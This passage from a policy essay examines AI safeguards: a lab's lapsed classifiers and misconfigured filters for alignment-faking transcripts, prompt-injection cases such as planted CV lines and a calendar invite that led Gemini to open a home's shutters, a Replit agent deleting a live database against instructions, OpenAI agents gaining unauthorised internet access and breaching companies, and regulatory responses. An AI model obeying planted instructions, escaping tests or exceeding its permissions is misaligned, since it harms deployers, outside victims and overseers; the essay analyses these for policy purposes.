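The worst of those failures concerned the protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. The company hires people through outside firms to talk to its models and rate the answers. Its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first used them, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, the traffic totaled about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

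The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which switched off the blocking and kept the traffic out of every review system. Many of the outside firms had not screened their workers well enough to keep out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and staff had typed on these systems. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from people whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but it rests on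 Anthropic's own search, and staff would not have seen any disguised requests that the model missed.

As far as anyone knows, this was only a near miss. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated this kind of biological risk "very low" while the gap was still open, because the report did not cover the contractors' systems. In August the company corrected the February rating to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps existed. Outside readers of the February report could not have known it was wrong.

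The August report describes another safeguard that failed unnoticed. Anthropic tries to filter its training data to remove transcripts in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, but the filters had been set up wrongly for several generations of models. In both cases the company had adopted the safeguard and believed it was working. A lab can therefore meet its if-then commitment on paper without having the protection.

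### A deadline that only the lab can read

A capability threshold works somewhat like a fixed date because people know in advance what they must finish before it arrives, though the two differ in who controls the deadline. A lab also controls access to its own models. Nobody could legitimately use Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval, just as no website could get the major browsers to accept a SHA-1 certificate after 2017.

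| | Year 2000 | SHA-1 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the deadline? | The calendar | Browser makers | The lab |
| Who can tell that it has arrived? | Anyone | Anyone | Mainly the lab, from its own tests |
| Who can postpone it? | Nobody | Browser makers | The lab |
| What happens to those who miss it? | Their systems may fail | Browsers reject their certificates | Criticism, and legal penalties in some places |

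Browser makers could enforce the SHA-1 deadline because they imposed it on other companies. An AI lab imposes its threshold only on itself and cannot make rivals stop. The lab that waits therefore bears the disadvantage, as the first mover did in the earlier example of two rival firms. The Responsible Scaling Policy includes an appendix on competitors.

Outside checks on AI labs are growing, but the labs mostly set the terms. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, has had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report. Anthropic did publish a critique by one of its own models, which had access to internal documents and messages and worked for 24 minutes. The critique described the section under review as largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the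 full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published the report anyway.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards group, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Karnofsky had presented voluntary commitments partly as trials of rules that regulators could later enforce. The frameworks have given regulators thresholds, tests and safeguards to copy, and evidence of how each can fail when labs inspect themselves.

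## Safeguards among companies that deploy AI

Safety frameworks cover a handful of labs, but a very large number of organisations use those labs' models. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the British government's technology department, DSIT, questioned 2,112 businesses and found that 21 per cent had adopted some AI tools. That is about 300,000 firms across Britain.

Few of these companies are equipped to judge the risks. Only 30 per cent of businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, and past experience gives them little reason to do more. Businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year estimated a median cost of zero for the most disruptive one, and only about one in twenty put it above £4,000. DSIT cautions that a survey of this size can miss rare, very expensive incidents, which matter most in deciding whether a safeguard is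 worth buying.

Deployers also depend on their suppliers. A shop that uses a chatbot cannot retrain the model behind it, but it does control what the model can read and do. A deployer's incentive to be careful depends on who would be harmed. If its AI agent pays a false invoice, the deployer loses money, but if its chatbot harms a child, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company.

### Agents that read strangers' messages

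Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for an interview. The model may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads. The danger is greater with an agent, which can act on the planted instructions by forwarding files or making payments.

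David C (2023), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave companies an early official warning in *Exercise caution building off LLMs*. It advised them to treat language models like unfinished test software and suggested that they might not let one make transactions for customers.

In SQL injection, an older and similar attack, attackers typed database commands into a web form and the website ran them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. Programmers now commonly use database tools that treat visitors' input as data rather than commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent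 prompt injection.

Deployers can limit what a hijacked agent can do, starting with its permissions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries told organisations never to give an agent broad access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In their example, a purchasing agent has access to a firm's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent can approve payments, and the logs show only the trusted agent's activity.

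A deployer can also require a person to approve risky actions, or isolate the agent while it reads untrusted material. For isolation, David C passes on the rule that an agent handling a stranger's message should have no more power than the stranger. Logs help too, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces.

These protections all make an agent less useful. An agent that stops for approval before every email saves little time.

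### How many deployers have the protections

Of the British businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24 per cent had security practices for its risks. Another 38 per cent planned to introduce them within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to. Some of these firms were not yet using AI, so the share with such practices could be higher among actual users.

Industry surveys cover larger organisations in more detail. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 65 per cent of the organisations it surveyed had experienced at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Paypers reports further results in *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

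| Protection | Share of organisations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or occasional reviews of agents' permissions | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Human review of higher-risk actions only | 53% | The Paypers |
| Agents get only the access their task needs | 33% | Lagonsin |
| Human review of most tasks | 24% | The Paypers |
| A formal process for retiring old agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance |
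| Automatic blocking of an agent that exceeds its scope | 11% | The Paypers |

Organisations seem to rely more on people and rules than on technical limits, and not mainly because they are unaware of the risks. In a survey described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 81 per cent agreed that someone could manipulate an agent into revealing passwords or access tokens, yet 39 per cent reported only logging and monitoring after the agent had acted.

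These figures come from different samples, and a company that sells access controls co-published the survey Lagonsin describes. The same caution applies to a more encouraging result from Apono, another vendor. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, reports that most of the 250 senior security staff Apono surveyed were slowing their agent projects because of the risks, which is also a safeguard and needs no new technology.

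Demonstrated attacks have not settled the matter. Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn’t a Security Strategy*, an essay by a veteran security engineer, describes how researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini assistant stored in its long-term memory. When the user later said "thanks", the assistant opened the shutters of the user's home. The engineer argues that safe defaults ended most SQL injection, which training every programmer would not have done, and wants the same approach for agents. David C's objection does not rule out this approach, because a default can restrict an agent's access even if nothing can stop it from obeying planted text.

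One company did change a default after an incident, though the cause was excessive access rather than prompt injection. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating the databases customers experiment on from those in live use, as careful software teams had done for decades.

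### Chatbots used by minors

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, and OpenAI build their own models. They are also deployers because they decide who can use their chatbots and on what terms.

Regulators had raised concerns about children's safety before the deaths that led to lawsuits. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika, partly because of risks to minors. The next month it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, citing the lack of an age check among other reasons. OpenAI restored the service in April after adding an age question that relied on users to answer honestly.

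| Date | Warning, harm or legal action | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide in February of her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14 | Character.AI announces messages directing users to a crisis line and tighter limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April aged 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls and launches them in September |
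| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots that act as companions | In October Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with several families; a California law on companion chatbots takes effect | OpenAI begins estimating ChatGPT users' ages and restricting accounts that seem to belong to minors |

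The order of events fits the belief that companies adopt safeguards only after an incident better than the SHA-1 or Year 2000 cases do. Lawsuits were probably an important source of pressure, because Character.AI announced its first new protections on the day Garcia sued. Regulators and reporters were also pressing the companies by the autumn of 2025. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

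Some protections were available long before companies used them. Character.AI could have closed open-ended chat at any time to users who gave their age as under 18, but it would have lost their business. Estimating the age of users who lie about it is harder. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and fixing this problem meant improving the model.

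OpenAI's parental controls worked only if a parent and a teenager linked their accounts, so a teenager whose parents did nothing got little from them. Age estimation protects that teenager by default, but adults have to prove their age if the system mistakes them for children.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In Utah, a company needed permission before its AI system could start prescribing, because a person ordinarily needs a state licence to practise medicine there, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state's Office of AI Policy can relax existing rules for one product for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

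In October 2026 the office and the state's licensing division let Nolla Health start a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

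These stages should reveal common errors but could miss rare ones. If one patient in 200 suffered a serious reaction, a group of 100 would include no such case about 61 per cent of the time, and a group of 500 about 8 per cent. That risk is reasonable for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

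The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prevents Nolla from loosening the safety protocol on its own, since every party has to sign a change. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output, as standard software licences do.

An earlier pilot suggests that the state does not automatically stop requiring physicians to authorise each request. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Seven months later a physician still had to authorise every request, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians had agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommended renewals, or 97 per cent if a second physician's approval counts. Nolla needs 95 per cent. The Utah Office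 of AI Policy requires another renewal pilot, by Legion Health, to reach more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

The evidence is limited, partly because Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results, although the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no serious safety incidents after about three months, but it also reports that outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse by users.

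Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's suspension in April, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members did help plan Nolla's pilot. Critics could also object that the state is weakening a protection rather than adding one. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford analysis, notes that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. Both objections are fair, but the state could require staged review only because the older licensing law already prohibited such systems by default.

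### Who controls the default

| | AI agents | Chatbots used by minors | AI prescriptions in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the default? | The agent's supplier, then each deployer | The chatbot company | The state |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The agent keeps the access it has | Minors keep the access they have | The AI cannot prescribe |
| Who bears most of the harm? | The deployer and people whose data it holds | The child and family | The patient |
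| What came before the main protections? | Often an incident | Deaths and lawsuits | An existing law |

A chatbot company can change the default for all its users. Defaults are harder to enforce for agents, because a supplier can ship one with narrow permissions and a deployer can widen them immediately. Replit's fix worked partly because the company ran the databases as well as the agent. A supplier whose agent connects to a customer's own email has less control, though it can still require approval for payments unless an administrator turns off that requirement.

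Regulators could require approval before release for more uses of AI, but licensing every agent that reads email would take far more inspectors than overseeing a few prescription pilots. For its prescription pilot, Utah already had a law, a licensing agency and physicians able to judge the AI's answers. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the state had also made an agreement with ElizaChat, whose mental-health app schools can offer to teenagers. So a state can review a product for minors before its release, at least where the company asks for permission.

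### Insurers and large customers

Insurers and large customers can require safeguards without a new law, and in ordinary cyber security they have changed what firms do. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections, such as prompt software updates. DSIT found that in a year the share of businesses holding the certificate rose from 21 to 35 per cent among large businesses and from 5 to 12 per cent among small ones. One small firm told DSIT that it was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity said that insurance without the certificate would be prohibitively expensive.

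The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21 to 41 per cent in the same year, but only 11 per cent of all businesses require one. Smaller buyers have less power over suppliers or use less of it. One medium-sized firm, for example, bought customer-management software that lacked two-factor login, even though the employee responsible for security had objected.

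None of this evidence concerns AI, and Cyber Essentials does not test whether an agent has too much access. Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses involving generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer with such a policy bears more of the loss, so it has more reason to be careful if it knows about the exclusion. But it does not learn from the exclusion which permissions to remove, as it would if the insurer made cover conditional on narrow access.

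## How AI safeguards could be required before harm

Insurers and large customers can pressure the firms they deal with to adopt safeguards, but few of them can examine an AI lab's tests. Legislators therefore have to set the requirements for AI labs, and they must first decide how much evidence of danger they need.

### How much evidence a law needs

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It also covered the companies that supply the computing power to train those models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (Newsom, 2024).

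Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by how much money and computing power went into them. A large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks, while a smaller, specialised model that was just as dangerous could have escaped them. Newsom wanted rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of what AI systems can do and how that is changing.

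Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the suggestion that it had no empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he added that nobody can enforce an industry's voluntary commitments and that the veto left developers of an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom and Wiener agreed that the law should come before a catastrophe, but they disagreed about what counts as evidence when none has happened yet. Others set a higher bar for evidence, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. There is a reasonable case for that position, because a rule against an imagined danger costs money whether or not the danger is real. The Year 2000 repairs, for example, included inspections of refrigerators.

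The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose a rule that proves useless, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect anybody.

The earlier example of a firm with an option to wait showed that waiting is worthwhile only if useful information arrives in the meantime from a source other than a disaster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that it will arrive unprompted. They point out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history doesn't prove that any particular call for evidence is insincere, and Newsom's does not seem to be. Their more useful point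 is that governments can cause more evidence to be produced. They list 15 goals for rules that would help people identify and study AI's risks, and find that the US, the EU, China and four other countries could all do much more.

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, similarly argues that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from Newsom's request for expert advice after the veto, takes a broad view of evidence that includes modelling, tests and the history of other technologies, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

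The warnings at OpenAI support the case for rules of this kind, because evidence of the problem existed inside the company for weeks before the public learned of it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs many defences besides well-behaved models. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, the ability of institutions to cope with AI that someone misuses or builds badly. They criticise some of the industry's strongest opponents for concentrating on slowing the technology down.

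Resilience is valuable because a lab's safeguards protect nobody from a model the lab did not build. But it consists largely of measures like patching software and replacing weak encryption, which organisations have been slow to adopt in earlier migrations. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and the same limit applies to society's defences. A rule for labs has to cover only a few companies, so legislators could probably get results from it sooner, even if resilience matters more in the long run.

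### The levers in AI law

AI law has counterparts to the measures that drove earlier migrations, though many are still only proposals. The fullest recent set is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. It outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

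Three existing laws matter most. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

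| Lever | What it could mean for AI | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or trigger | A risk assessment each time a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Amodei's proposals | Not law |
| Gatekeeper | A regulator that can block a model | EU AI Act; Amodei's proposals | In force in the EU for models on the market; Amodei's proposals are not law |
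| Default | A waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor | Amodei's proposals | Not law; Anthropic has its own 14-day wait |
| Demonstration | Tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave | EU AI Act | In force |
| Incident reporting | Reports to a public office within a fixed time | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force in California; due in New York in January |
| Protection for shared information | Confidential reports and protected whistleblowers | SB 53 | In force |
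| Liability | Fines for breaking the rules | SB 53 and the EU AI Act | In force |

The laws in force mostly require disclosure and testing by labs. The EU can also take a model off its market, but none of the three laws gives a regulator an explicit power to stop a lab from training a model or using it internally.

### Triggers, gatekeepers and defaults

Nobody knows when an AI model will become dangerous, so a law cannot simply set a date for requiring safeguards, as browser makers did for dropping SHA-1. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

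Newsom's objection to SB 1047 still applies to these thresholds, because a model just under the line may be as dangerous as one just over it. Legislators keep basing thresholds on computing power because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it once training is under way.

The event that triggers a duty matters as much as the threshold. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so a duty that begins at a product's launch would have begun too late. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would take place at the start of training and again when a lab begins to use the model internally. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

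Regulators are the gatekeepers with the most direct power. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could then block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also wants a defined procedure so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret.

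Cloud companies could also act as gatekeepers, since labs train much of their AI in data centres belonging to a few firms. SB 1047 would have required those firms to take on duties, but SB 53 dropped the requirement. Cloud companies are less independent of the labs than browser makers were of certificate issuers. Google develops AI itself, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in labs. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer buys, but it cannot tell from that what the customer's model can do.

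Government purchasers could refuse to buy from a lab whose tests have an open connection to the internet, much as the June 2026 order on encryption seeks to bind federal contractors. None of the proposals in the table includes such a rule. Someone would also need to check compliance, as the IRS's unfinished IPv6 paperwork showed.

A default for labs would specify what happens to a new model when nobody makes a decision. Amodei's main example concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human involvement. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, and no outsider can enforce it.

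Legislators have written few defaults of this kind into law. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves most of the contents to the developer. The developer can still change a threshold, though if it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The compliance requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

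### Demonstrations and incident reports

Cryptographers could demonstrate the weakness of MD5 and SHA-1 without anybody's permission. Demonstrating a danger in an AI model is harder because the lab controls access to the model and the proof may itself be dangerous. Researchers cannot, for example, publish a working recipe for a weapon to show that a model provides one.

Outsiders therefore need access to more than a model's answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an earlier paper by Casper and other researchers, argues that auditors cannot do rigorous work if they can only type requests and read the answers, with no view of the model's inner workings. The EU requires makers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and document the results, which in practice leaves much of the testing to the maker. Amodei would require every frontier company to give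 evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices, as Anthropic agreed to do for METR.

Incident reporting is the best-developed tool in AI law, but much of it depends on harm. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. If OpenAI's staff had been required to report the unauthorised internet access they saw in late May, California would have known by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

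SB 53 probably did not oblige them to report the May events. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and agents looking around the internet caused neither. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Whether the May events fitted that category is arguable. The law therefore covers near misses only in marginal cases, although reports of near misses are the ones that would come in time to prevent harm.

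A rule requiring labs to report any unauthorised access by a model, harmful or not, would close that gap. It would also bring in many trivial cases that regulators would have to sort through. Airlines improved after near misses with obvious danger but not after other near misses, so people may learn little from undramatic reports unless somebody analyses them.

Incident reporting can also cross borders. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. An agent that escapes a test in one country can attack a company in another, and cross-border reporting is one of the few measures that could reach beyond American and European law.

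### Protected information and fines

SB 53 includes two protections similar to those a 1998 law gave companies that shared Year 2000 test results. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests and protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Confidentiality has a drawback, as the NSA's unexplained warning about encryption showed. If the details reach only a state office, other labs with the same open connection learn nothing. Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's public disclosure. A useful system would pass the lesson to other labs quickly, even if it hid the company's name.

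The penalties in American law are small for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The EU can fine a maker of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

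Pausing a large training run for a few weeks probably costs a leading lab far more than $1 million, so the California fine alone would not persuade a lab to pause. The fine may still help by drawing attention to a violation, much as regular reports got federal agencies to sign their internet domains without heavy penalties.

### Where the comparison with software migrations fails

Some AI dangers have an agreed fix, just as SHA-1 had an agreed replacement. Specialists agree that a test environment should have no open route to the internet and that somebody should read its logs, so a law could require both. But nobody has a method that reliably makes a powerful model honest, so a law cannot require labs to use one. It can instead require tests, reports or a delay.

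Compliance is also harder to check, because no test shows whether a model is safe as simply as a website's certificate shows which hash function its issuer used. A model may fail to show an ability it has. It may also do well on tasks that are easy to mark but badly on open-ended work, and Kapoor and colleagues believe this gap is growing. In their first trials of AI agents as researchers, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A trigger based on easily marked tests could therefore go off long before the danger it is meant to signal.

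Post-quantum planners also do not know when the threat will arrive, which is the unknown *z* in Mosca's inequality. But quantum engineers can at least track qubit counts and error rates, while AI specialists disagree about which measurements would show that a dangerous threshold is close.

The small number of frontier labs makes it easier to require safeguards before harm. If each lab independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a rule, the chance that all of them do is about 77 per cent with five labs but only about 8 per cent with 50. Inspectors can also watch five companies far more closely than the thousands of organisations that had to fix Heartbleed.

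Even so, 77 per cent leaves considerable room for trouble, and Stanton reports Amodei's warning that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, however careful the others were. Competition gives each lab a reason to break ranks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the labs' position to a race between two rival firms, in which each does better by going without the safeguard.

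Amodei has long argued that a lab can turn this competition into a "race to the top". The clearest mechanism is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that candidates can see and that cost little, but Amodei heads the company that benefits from the story. He now wants legislation because voluntary action will not bind everyone.

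### Objections to binding rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the large labs want rules because rules help them. In September 2026 he presented the alarm over AI as a political ploy for the major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei published the November proposals, Sacks called them "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

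Regulatory capture is a real risk because compliance costs are largely fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20 per cent from one earning $100 million. A limit on the industry's pace could also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins.

Legislators can deal with the first problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 partly does. But a small company could build a dangerous model, so the exemption should probably depend on the model's capabilities as well as the company's revenue. The second problem is harder. Amodei partly answers it by asking for a government that can block Anthropic's own models, which is an unusual request from a company. But an established firm can accept strict rules more easily if it expects to help write them. Legislators should judge each proposal by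 what it would do, whatever its supporters' motives.

Antitrust law is a separate obstacle because competitors who agree to slow down together are agreeing to restrict what they sell. *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, an opinion article on the conservative site The Patriot Post (2026), says that suspending the law would let the labs "form a cartel". On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

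Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman is right about much of the work. No lab needed a rival's consent to close its test environments, and labs can publish what went wrong without agreeing on prices or release dates. For a joint slowdown, however, legislation answers the antitrust objection better than a waiver does, because companies can obey a waiting period set by law without agreeing with one another.

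Rules in one country may also let another take the lead. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for what he calls super intelligence wins outright. Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to hold back China: export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres, stronger protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

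This answer is partial because it would work only while the American lead was longer than the delay, and it depends on export controls that smugglers try to evade. The objection is much weaker against less demanding safeguards, such as sealing a test environment or reporting a break-in, which do not slow a lab enough to make it lose a lead over China.

The last objection is that a law could lock in the wrong safeguard. If governments had required SIKE, the post-quantum method that researchers broke in about an hour, they would have left everyone exposed. Newsom made a version of this argument in his veto message when he called for rules that keep pace with the technology. Cryptographers addressed the problem by making methods easy to replace. An AI law can similarly require a result, such as a test environment the AI cannot escape, and let a regulator choose and update the method.

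Federal law could lock in weak rules by overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed weak rules and suspended the state laws, the country could have less protection than before.

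Cost is a strong argument for a single national law, since a company that faces 50 different sets of rules spends money on lawyers instead of safeguards. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. But only a few states have laws like this for frontier developers today, and New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53.

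### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including those of senior executives. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

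The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that AI may "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world needs to pace it. Like an if-then commitment, the letter could attract people who disagree about when the danger will come. In Kingdon's terms, the signatories were trying to have a solution ready before the policy window closed.

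The breach clearly affected some of the people with power over the labs, though the timing alone does not show that it led to the letter. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Altman later said that the industry might have to pace AI's development to give society time to prepare.

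Other factors also contributed. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing first how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Sinha traces that month's debate to the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Sinha also counts at least one such burst of concern every year since 2023, so this one may fade as well.

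### What could pass after July

The first federal response was voluntary. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

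The accord has some value. Amodei says it advocates embedded evaluators across the industry, or something close to them, and an audit can find an open internet connection. But it resembles CISA's request for memory-safety plans, because nobody enforced that request or counted the plans.

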